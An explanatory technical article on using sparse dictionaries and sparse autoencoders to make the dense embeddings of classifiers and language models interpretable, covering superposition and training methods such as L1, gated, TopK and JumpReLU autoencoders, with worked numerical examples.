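# Sparse dictionary features for making the dense embeddings of neural classifiers readable

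## Why are dense embeddings hard to read, and what does a sparse dictionary change?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the object they show or online comments into toxic and harmless. To classify an input, the network computes a series of intermediate vectors called embeddings, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the list is called a dimension. Embeddings are usually dense, meaning that nearly every number is nonzero for every input, and a single dimension seldom has a meaning that a person could put into words.

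A sparse dictionary rewrites a dense embedding in a form that may be easier to read. The dictionary is a long list of directions learned from many embeddings, and each embedding becomes a weighted sum of only a few directions. The weights make up the sparse code. Each coordinate of the code is a feature, which is nonzero only for some inputs. Researchers now usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that encodes an embedding into a sparse code and then reconstructs the embedding from that code.

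### From input to class score

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a classifier as two parts joined end to end. Every layer except the last helps to turn the input into an embedding $x$ with $n$ dimensions. The last layer, the decision layer, holds one weight per dimension for each class and adds up:

$$s_c = w_{c,1}x_1 + w_{c,2}x_2 + \dots + w_{c,n}x_n + b_c$$

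Here $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

The classifier's score is a sum in which each dimension contributes its value times its weight, so anyone can list the largest contributions. But the list is useless to someone who doesn't know what the dimensions respond to, and guessing from the weights can be badly wrong. Wong and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive from negative sentences, then found the words that activate each of the dimensions with the largest weights for "positive". The second most heavily weighted dimension responded to words with a negative meaning.

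The sum is also long. ResNet-50, an image classifier in the same paper, adds up 2,048 weighted dimensions for each of 1,000 classes, which takes about two million weights. The most heavily weighted dimensions don't necessarily determine the decision. When Wong and colleagues kept only the top five dimensions of the sentiment classifier, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, close to chance. When they removed only those five, accuracy was 91.3%. Understanding the top five dimensions would therefore explain very little about how this classifier decides.

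### What single dimensions look like

The problem is easy to see in word vectors, because one can list the words that score highest on a dimension. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) did this in *SPINE* for GloVe, a widely used set of 300-dimensional vectors learned from which words occur near each other in text. They picked a few words at random and looked up the dimensions on which each word has its largest absolute values. One top dimension for "mathematics" has "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" as its leading words. Another has "robes", "tito", "aviation", "backward" and "dioceses". The first of these dimensions is also a top dimension for "remote".

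Subramanian and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,000 features on the same vectors. The leading features for "mathematics" now had top words such as "equations", "theory" and "quantum", or "professor", "graduate" and "degree". With word2vec, another set of word vectors, the code for "remote" separated two senses. One feature covered hilly and mountainous places, and another had "button", "click" and "keyboard". These few words are only illustrations, and the same paper also tests the features with human judges.

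Part of the trouble with GloVe is that nothing makes its axes special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a short argument for word embeddings in general. Multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights $W$ of the next layer by $M^{-1}$. Since

$$(WM^{-1})(Mx) = Wx,$$

every output stays the same, yet each dimension is now a different mixture of the old ones. If the network works equally well with any set of axes, there is no reason to expect a concept to lie along one of them. The argument fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, because then a change of axes does change the output. Coordinates of this sort are neurons, the outputs of single units, and they have a better chance of meaning something.

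### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons are readable. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular angle, and one that responds to dog heads in any pose. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether it was detecting a shape that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it strongly. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

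A neuron like this is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if two neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

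The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one concept also produces a weak signal for others. This interference stays low if most concepts are absent from most inputs, since few then occur together.

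Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, on perpendicular axes. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen and that rarer concepts encourage it. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far this describes large networks.

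Neurons can also become polysemantic without any shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, was enough to produce them. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a network has to predict which of four equally likely words, A to D, comes next, using a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network is certain about A and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

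The loss in this example is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, so the argument should apply to them. Under superposition, the separate concepts are still present in the embedding and their directions can be found, but the one-neuron network gives A and B identical embeddings, so no dictionary could tell them apart.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and that its inputs can contain three concepts, which point along

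$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

The directions are 120 degrees apart. An input that contains only concept 2, at strength 2, has the embedding $x = 2d_2 = (-1,\ 1.73)$.

In this input, concept 2 at strength 2 gives a value of −1 on the first dimension. Concept 3 at strength 2 would give the same value, as would concepts 2 and 3 together at strength 1 each. If a class has a weight of −3 on this dimension, its score rises by 3 in all three cases, and a reader can't tell from the −1 which concepts were responsible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that one coordinate can cut across several meaningful directions. The sparse code for the same input is $(0, 2, 0)$, and its only nonzero entry belongs to concept 2.

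In general, two numbers cannot determine three. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows why with the same three directions, using red, green and blue as the concepts. The directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths does not change the embedding. The codes $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 1)$ both give $(-1,\ 1.73)$, as do infinitely many others.

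Only one code for this embedding has no negative strengths and at most two nonzero ones. These conditions force the smallest strength to be zero, which fixes the other two. Sparsity alone is not enough here, because $(-2, 0, -2)$ gives the same embedding and also has only two nonzero strengths.

One simple way to find the code is to take the inner product of $x$ with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and set the negative values to zero. The result is $(0, 2, 0)$. The encoder of a basic sparse autoencoder works in much the same way, with learned weights and offsets. This method is not exact, because interference between directions can change the result. For example, if the input contains concept 2 at strength 2 and concept 3 at strength 1, the method returns $(0, 1.5, 0)$, which omits concept 3.

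Even an exact method depends on the inputs being sparse. In the colour version, a medium salmon with red, green and blue at $(1, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ has the same embedding as a dark red at $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 0, 0)$, so the two conditions select the dark red whichever colour went in. The example is also easier than the real problem because the three directions are given. In a trained network, nobody knows the directions or how many there are, so the dictionary has to be learned from the embeddings.

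### From image patches to language models

Sparse dictionaries were used to explain the visual cortex before they were used to read neural networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the Cornell psychologists Olshausen and Field conjectured that any natural image needs only a few descriptors out of a large set. They learned 192 descriptors from small patches of nature photographs, using an objective that traded accurate reconstruction against sparsity. Most of the descriptors were localized and oriented, much like the patterns to which simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond. This first dictionary was smaller than its input, since each patch had 256 pixels. The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, as in the three-concept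 example.

Researchers first tried to make embeddings readable with word vectors. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues factored a table of word co-occurrences into sparse vectors with no negative entries. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues started instead from dense vectors that had already been trained. They converted 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into 3,000-dimensional vectors in which 91% of the entries were zero. Later work on classifiers and language models adopted the approach of starting from finished dense vectors.

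Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason why this might work. Under their model of how text arises, the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses (the garment, the drawn match) would have, and each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. We cannot recover the senses from the vector for "tie" alone, because infinitely many sums produce it. Arora and colleagues therefore learned about 2,000 directions for the whole vocabulary at once, so that the garment sense of "tie" could share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket". A year later, SPINE used an autoencoder instead of the older factorization methods.

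According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), researchers first studied language models through single neurons, then turned to dictionaries because so many neurons proved polysemantic. Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues followed in October with a study that centred on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. By the next spring, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, as described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). On average, fewer than 300 of those features were active for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

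### Sparse, readable, explanatory

The claims that a code is sparse, that its features are readable, and that those features explain a decision each need separate evidence. Counting nonzero entries can show that a code is sparse. A feature is readable if a person can describe which inputs activate it and the description holds up on new inputs. Readable features explain a decision only if the classifier's score depends on them.

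Sparsity does not guarantee that a code is readable. Before Bricken and colleagues settled on autoencoders, they tried to train language models that would be readable from the start, even letting only one neuron fire at a time, which is the sparsest possible code. The neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason in the A-to-D example. A dictionary learned after the model is trained minimizes a different loss, so it will not necessarily fail in the same way.

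A readable feature can be irrelevant to the decision. In the two-dimensional example, a class with weights $(0, 1)$ gets the same score however strong concept 1 is, because $d_1$ has no second component. Even if the feature for concept 1 were perfectly clear, it would explain nothing about that class. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text without contributing to the model's own judgement of it.

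The work on Claude 3 Sonnet has strong evidence for sparsity and a good deal for readability, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to both text and photographs. Its evidence for explanation is weaker. Templeton and colleagues could change the model's output in the expected direction by changing a feature, so at least some features have the effects that their descriptions suggest. However, the decoded codes accounted for as little as 65% of the variance in the embeddings, leaving the rest as reconstruction error that no feature describes. Templeton and colleagues also wrote that they had no rigorous method for checking whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

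## How is a sparse dictionary trained?

Training a dictionary means finding directions, and a code for each embedding, that keep both the reconstruction error and the number of active features low. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't minimize the number of active features directly. It changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, but lowering a feature's value from 0.50 to 0.49 doesn't change how many features are active. Most of the methods below differ in what they use in place of the number of active features.

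### Sparse coding with an L1 penalty

For their sparse word vectors, Faruqui and colleagues minimized

$$\sum_i \|x_i - Da_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a_i\|_1 + \tau\|D\|_2^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the dense vector of word $i$, $a_i$ is its code, and the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a chosen constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. The third keeps the directions from growing long.

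Unlike a count of the nonzero values, the L1 penalty has a slope that training can follow. It pushes on a small value as hard as on a large one, so it can drive a value to zero. A penalty on the squared values would push less as a value shrank.

In the earlier example with three directions, the codes $(0, 2, 0)$, $(1, 3, 1)$ and $(-2, 0, -2)$ all rebuild the embedding $(-1,\ 1.73)$. Their absolute values add up to 2, 5 and 4 respectively, so the first has the lowest L1 penalty of the three. It also has the lowest L1 penalty of all the codes that rebuild this embedding.

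Faruqui and colleagues also trained a version in which the codes could not be negative, because earlier work had linked non-negative features with interpretability. With this constraint, a reader does not have to interpret a negative amount of a concept.

Ordinary gradient steps tend to leave tiny nonzero values instead of exact zeros, so Faruqui and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps a running average of the gradient of the squared error for each entry of the code. If the size of the average is $\lambda$ or less, the entry becomes zero, so a feature is active only if it reduces the error faster than it adds to the penalty. The non-negative version also sets any negative entry to zero after each step.

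The main drawback for a classifier is that each code must be optimized separately. That is fine for a fixed vocabulary, but a classifier keeps receiving new inputs, and each new embedding would need its own optimization.

### The ReLU autoencoder

An autoencoder learns a function that produces the code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues used the version that became standard, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out as a baseline. It works as follows:

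1. Subtract the decoder bias $b_{dec}$, a learned vector that acts as a centre for the embeddings.
2. Multiply the result by the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ and add the encoder bias $b_{enc}$. This gives one number per feature, called the pre-activation.
3. Apply a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The result is the sparse code $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$.
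4. Decode with $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary directions.
5. Compute the loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$, and adjust both matrices and both biases to lower it.

If the rows of the encoder are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ and the biases are zero, the first three steps are the inner-product method from the example, with pre-activations of −1, 2 and −1. The decoder returns the original embedding, so the error is zero and the loss is just the penalty, which is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ when $\lambda = 0.4$. An encoder that produced $(1, 3, 1)$ would also give zero error, but its loss would be $0.4 \times (1 + 3 + 1) = 2$.

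The autoencoder is fast, but it can be less accurate than sparse coding. This encoder misses concept 3 when the correct code is $(0, 2, 1)$, whereas non-negative sparse coding with a very small $\lambda$ would give nearly the correct code. More training wouldn't fix this. The correct value of feature 2 is one linear function of $x$ when concept 2 occurs with concept 3 and a different one when it occurs with concept 1, but a single ReLU unit can compute only one of them. The newer autoencoders below have the same limitation, because they also compute each feature's value from one linear function.

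The example uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* does this too, partly to halve the memory needed and partly because the direction that detects a concept should be close to the one that represents it. Sharing directions did not hurt performance on embeddings from the main pathway through the language model, but it sometimes did on the outputs of the neuron layers. Most later autoencoders learn the encoding and decoding directions separately.

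The L1 penalty also has a loophole. If the encoder makes every feature value 100 times smaller and the decoder makes every direction 100 times longer, the reconstruction is unchanged and just as many features are active, but the penalty falls by 99%. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by keeping every decoder direction at length 1. Another solution, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, credit to Conerly and colleagues, is to multiply each feature value by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty:

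$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\|d_i\|_2$$

Rescaling then changes nothing, and the directions can have any length. The third term in Faruqui and colleagues' objective has this role, and they chose $\tau$ so that the directions had lengths close to 1.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes a feature pay for its strength as well as for being active. Suppose the autoencoder has already found that only concept 2 is present and has only to choose the value $f$ of its feature. Since $d_2$ has length 1, the loss is

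$$(2 - f)^2 + 0.4f$$

The slope is zero when $-2(2 - f) + 0.4 = 0$, which gives $f = 1.8$. Setting $f$ to the true strength, 2, would give a perfect reconstruction, but the loss is lower at 1.8. This bias is called shrinkage. When one feature is active, its value is $\lambda/2$ below its true strength, and a concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears from the code. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and more shrinkage.

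The error changes a classifier's scores. If a class has a weight of −3 on the first dimension, that dimension adds 3 to the class's score with the original embedding but only 2.7 with the reconstruction $1.8d_2 = (-0.9,\ 1.56)$.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in autoencoders trained on language models. They kept the features that the encoder activated and searched for the values of those features that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders, these values were higher on average than the encoder's, as one would expect if the penalty had pushed the encoder's values down.

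The penalty affects the directions as well as the values. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that scaling the values back up after training does not repair the directions.

### Other penalties: SPINE and DILA

SPINE, a 2017 word-vector autoencoder by Subramanian and colleagues, used two sparsity losses instead of L1. It limited each feature to values between 0 and 1 with a capped ReLU, which returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between.

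The average sparsity loss applies to each feature across the whole vocabulary. If $\rho_h$ is the mean value of feature $h$ over all words and $\rho^*$ is a target, which they set to 0.15, the loss is

$$\sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)^2$$

But a low average doesn't guarantee a sparse code. A feature can average 0.5 over four words by being fully active for two or half active for all four. The partial sparsity loss penalizes only the second case. It adds up $z(1 - z)$ over all feature values $z$. This term is zero when $z$ is 0 or 1 and highest when $z$ is 0.5. Adding this loss made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

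Subramanian and colleagues also tried L1 and gave two reasons for preferring their own losses. In their experiments, L1 needed a very large coefficient to make the top words of each feature equally coherent by an automatic measure, and this made the reconstruction poor. L1 also ignores how activity is spread over the features. For example, two features that can only be 0 or 1 could form two codes. In one code, the first feature is never active and the second is active for every word. In the other, each is active for half the words. Both codes have the same L1 penalty, but with a target of 0.15, the average sparsity loss is $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$ for the first code and $2 \times 0.35^2 \approx 0.25$ for the second.

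The cap also prevents a feature at 1 from showing that a concept is stronger than usual, and the partial sparsity loss pushes most active features towards 1. This may not matter much for a word list, but a classifier's score depends on the strength of each component of the embedding, so a nearly binary code would leave out information that affects the decision. The language-model autoencoders of 2023 went back to the plain ReLU and L1 penalty.

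DILA, a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes, uses L1 together with a penalty on the squared values. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, trained its autoencoder on

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|f\|_1 + \lambda_2\|f\|_2^2$$

averaged over the embeddings, with $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00001$. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net. Wu and colleagues credit both penalties with making the code sparse, but the squared penalty has almost no slope near zero, so the exact zeros must come from L1. What the squared penalty does is discourage large values. Using the same ten-to-one ratio in the example, the loss $(2 - f)^2 + 0.4f + 0.04f^2$ is lowest at $f \approx 1.73$, so shrinkage is slightly worse than with L1 alone. The squared penalty also favours sharing. If two features had the same direction, L1 would be indifferent between the codes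 $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, while the squared penalty would be 4 for the first and 2 for the second. That may make training more stable, but it works against sparsity.

### Gated autoencoders

In a ReLU autoencoder one number decides both whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argued that the L1 penalty is needed for the first job and harmful for the second, so they gave each job its own part of the encoder:

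$$f = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{gate}(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{mag}(x))$$

The gate $\pi_{gate}$ produces a 1 or a 0 for each feature, the magnitude part $\pi_{mag}$ produces a strength, and the code is their product. The two parts use the same encoder directions with different scales and biases, so the autoencoder needs only two extra parameters per feature.

The gate is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1, and a jump has no useful slope. The loss therefore has three terms. The first is the usual reconstruction error of the final code. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of $\pi_{gate}$, before the jump. With these two alone, only the penalty would train the gate, and it would switch everything off. The third term prevents this by adding the reconstruction error obtained when the positive part of $\pi_{gate}$ is decoded as if it were a code. A frozen copy of the decoder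 does this decoding, so the shrunken gate values do not affect the dictionary directions.

The extra decoding means each training step takes about 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more features to make the comparison fair. The gated autoencoders still had lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity at every site the researchers tested, in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the usual range of settings, the gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction, and they eliminated the shrinkage.

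### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their encoder computes all the pre-activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}))$$

The idea of keeping only the $k$ largest pre-activations comes from Makhzani and Frey's 2013 work on k-sparse autoencoders. The loss is just the squared reconstruction error. With $k = 1$, the pre-activations −1, 2 and −1 give $(0, 2, 0)$, and the 2 isn't reduced to 1.8 because there is no L1 penalty. Choosing $k$ also sets the number of active features directly, whereas L1 requires trying different values of $\lambda$ to see what sparsity results.

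When Gao and colleagues repeated their shrinkage test on TopK autoencoders, the values that gave the best reconstruction were no higher on average than the encoder's. Correcting the values in ReLU autoencoders closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so shrinkage is only part of the reason that TopK does better.

TopK gives every input exactly $k$ features, whether the input is simple or complicated, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal. The autoencoder also becomes tuned to the $k$ used in training. If it keeps many more features afterwards, the reconstruction gets worse, even though the code contains more information. Adding one eighth of the loss at $4k$ to the loss at $k$ during training fixed this, but slightly reduced accuracy at $k$.

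BatchTopK removes the fixed number of features per input. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one. With a batch of 1,000 inputs and $k = 50$, the encoder keeps the 50,000 largest values across the batch, so one input might use 20 features and another 90. An input's code then depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be odd in a working classifier. Using a fixed threshold after training avoids this. Gao and colleagues tried replacing TopK with a threshold in their own autoencoders, and with the two-value training it worked about as well as TopK.

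### JumpReLU

A threshold can also be part of training. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is about 2 when its concept is present and about 0.3 when it is absent, because other directions overlap with it. A ReLU keeps the 0.3, so the feature is active when it shouldn't be. Lowering the bias by 0.3 fixes this but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. JumpReLU uses a separate threshold $\theta$ for each feature. It sets pre-activations below $\theta$ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.3 to 0 and keeps the 2.

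The gated autoencoder turns out to be equivalent to this, since its two parts share their directions. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the activation function but replaced the three-term loss with the quantity everyone had wanted to minimize in the first place:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0$$

where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active features. For any single input this count is still flat, with no slope. Averaged over all possible inputs, it isn't. If the threshold of feature $i$ rises slightly, the feature switches off for the few inputs whose pre-activation was just above it. Each of them saves $\lambda$ in penalty and changes the reconstruction error. The slope of the average loss is

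$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation, $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often it falls right at the threshold, and $I_i$ is how much switching the feature off there harms the reconstruction. If the average harm is greater than $\lambda$, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold, so the feature becomes active more often.

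To estimate the slope from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used only the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. This amounts to treating the jump as a steep ramp when computing gradients. The estimates are noisy if the window is so narrow that it contains too few inputs, and biased if it is wide. The penalty affects only the thresholds. The reconstruction error alone trains all the other parameters, as in TopK.

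On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed embeddings better than gated autoencoders at the same sparsity, and as well as TopK or slightly better. It also takes less compute to train than either, since it needs no second decoding and no sorting. Gao and colleagues had found TopK the best overall, but they compared it with an earlier threshold method that still used L1. Each team found that its own method matched or beat the others, so the differences among the newer methods are probably small compared with their shared advantage over ReLU and L1.

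In *Jumping Ahead*, randomly chosen features from all three types were about equally interpretable, so better reconstruction didn't make the features easier to read. JumpReLU and TopK also produced more features that are active for over 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000.

### Features that never activate

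Large dictionaries tend to contain many dead features, which no input activates. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens. By that standard, only about 12 million of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features died when they did nothing to prevent it.

A dead feature usually stays dead because it gets no gradient. With a ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, this happens when the feature's pre-activation is always negative. With TopK, it happens when the feature is never among the $k$ largest. Dead features waste computation and leave fewer directions for reconstructing the embedding, though they don't mislead anyone who reads the sparse code.

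Bricken and colleagues occasionally gave dead features new starting weights, which they called resampling. Gao and colleagues used two other methods. First, they started each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, then let the two change separately. Second, they used the 512 dead features with the highest pre-activations to reconstruct the error $x - \hat{x}$ left by the main reconstruction. They multiplied the squared error of this second reconstruction by 1/32 and added it to the loss. This made training take about 10% more computation. In a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, 7% of the features, more than a million, were dead at the end of training.

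The choice of penalty also affects whether features stop activating. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that gated autoencoders no longer needed resampling once the L1 penalty accounted for the length of each direction. SPINE's average sparsity loss does not keep features from going inactive, because it penalizes a feature only for being too active.

### Exceptions inside features

All the autoencoder losses since SPINE sum a separate penalty for each input or, in BatchTopK's case, limit the total. Jin and colleagues argue that this encourages features with arbitrary exceptions. For example, a feature for words that start with S might fail to activate for "short" because a feature specific to that word activates instead, which is called feature absorption. Someone explaining a classifier would see a zero for "starts with S" and wrongly conclude that the embedding does not contain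 that information.

Training allows this because combining a general concept with a specific one in a single feature can lower the L1 penalty. Suppose that, for the word "short", the general concept has strength 3 and everything specific to the word has strength 4 in a perpendicular direction. With one feature for each, the penalty is proportional to $3 + 4 = 7$. A single feature that points along the sum would reconstruct the embedding equally well with a value of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. TopK also favours the single feature, because it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. Feature splitting, in which a broad concept such as mathematics breaks up into algebra, geometry and so on, has a similar advantage.

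Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the embedding on its own, as does a larger part that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the inner dictionaries held 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the features. A small dictionary has no room for a feature about "short", so its "starts with S" feature has to cover that word as well. OrtSAE, from 2025, instead penalizes dictionary directions for being similar to each other.

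The method that Jin and colleagues propose, C²R, adds a penalty that looks across a batch of inputs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

$M$ is the number of features and $Z_i$ lists the values of feature $i$ for every input in the batch. Feature $j(i)$ is the one whose direction is closest to feature $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

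Suppose ten inputs contain the general concept at strength 3, and one of them, "short", also contains a specific concept at strength 4 in a perpendicular direction. The L1 total is 34 if the two features stay separate and 32 if the specific feature absorbs the general one for that input, so L1 favours absorption. The sum of the two norms in the new penalty is $\sqrt{90} + 4 \approx 13.5$ with separate features and $9 + 5 = 14$ with absorption, so it favours separate features. The factor $\rho_i^2$ strengthens this preference because it is zero for perpendicular directions, so only the absorbed version is penalised. It also prevents the penalty from merging unrelated features.

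The reversal depends on the general concept being common. With two inputs instead of ten, the norms would total about 8.2 for separate features and 8 for absorption. Jin and colleagues derived the condition required for the reversal and found that it held in 88.1% of the absorption cases they checked.

The penalty reduced both splitting and absorption in BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka autoencoders had even less of both, but were the only ones in the comparison to reconstruct noticeably worse. The new penalty hardly changed the automated interpretation scores. Perhaps these scores are not sensitive to a few missing words, since a description such as "starts with S" would still be right for most inputs.

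### Non-negative matrix factorization for image classifiers

Work on image classifiers often uses an older method with no encoder. In their comparison of neurons and dictionary elements, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used CRAFT, which collects the embeddings of many images as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looks for

$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\ D \ge 0} \|A - ZD^\top\|_F$$

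The rows of $Z$ are the codes, the columns of $D$ are the directions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Faruqui and colleagues required only the codes to be non-negative. Here the directions must be non-negative too, so the method can add patterns together but not subtract them.

Colin and colleagues gave two reasons for using this factorization rather than a sparse autoencoder. First, the embeddings they studied are the output of a ReLU and contain no negative numbers, whereas an autoencoder can learn directions with negative entries. This reason is not decisive, since a direction with negative entries can still be part of a sum that has none. Second, they considered the factorization more stable, because the results of autoencoders depend heavily on their training settings.

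This objective has no term that penalizes active features. The codes tend to be sparse because non-negative parts can't cancel each other out, but there is no $\lambda$ or $k$ to adjust, so the number of directions matters more. With as many directions as neurons, the method can use the neurons themselves as its dictionary and reach zero error without making anything easier to read. A dictionary with fewer directions than neurons prevents this, but it can't separate more concepts than the layer has dimensions, which is what superposition would require. The method also can't handle embeddings with negative entries, such as those in the three-direction example.

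### Frozen embeddings or joint training

Most of these dictionaries describe a network that has already finished training. One runs the network on many inputs, stores the embeddings and trains the dictionary on them, while the network stays frozen. Subramanian and colleagues pointed out that this is practical for word vectors because it works however the vectors were produced and doesn't need the huge body of text used to produce them. For a classifier, another advantage is that the features describe the classifier people actually use.

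The drawback is that squared error counts errors in all parts of the embedding equally, whether or not they affect the classifier's decision. For a class with weights $(0, 1)$, the first dimension has no effect on the score, but an error there adds as much to the loss as an equal error in the second. Because the number of active features is limited, training may use some of them to reconstruct large but irrelevant parts of the embedding and miss a small part that changes the prediction.

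Joint training adds the classifier's own loss. Wu and colleagues did this in two stages. They first trained DILA's autoencoder on all the embeddings of the training notes. Then they trained the autoencoder and the classifier together on

$$L = \lambda_{saenc}L_{saenc} + L_{BCE}$$

where $L_{saenc}$ is the autoencoder loss with its two penalties and $L_{BCE}$ is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting many yes-or-no labels. They set $\lambda_{saenc}$ to one millionth to stop the autoencoder loss from dominating. The L1 penalty then has a weight of only $10^{-10}$ relative to the classification loss. It's possible, therefore, that the sparsity of the final code comes mainly from the first stage, and that the second stage mostly adapts the features to the labels.

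Training the dictionary jointly with the classifier can direct features towards whatever helps the prediction, but it also changes the classifier. The features then explain the new classifier, so an organization that wants to understand one it already uses would have to replace it.

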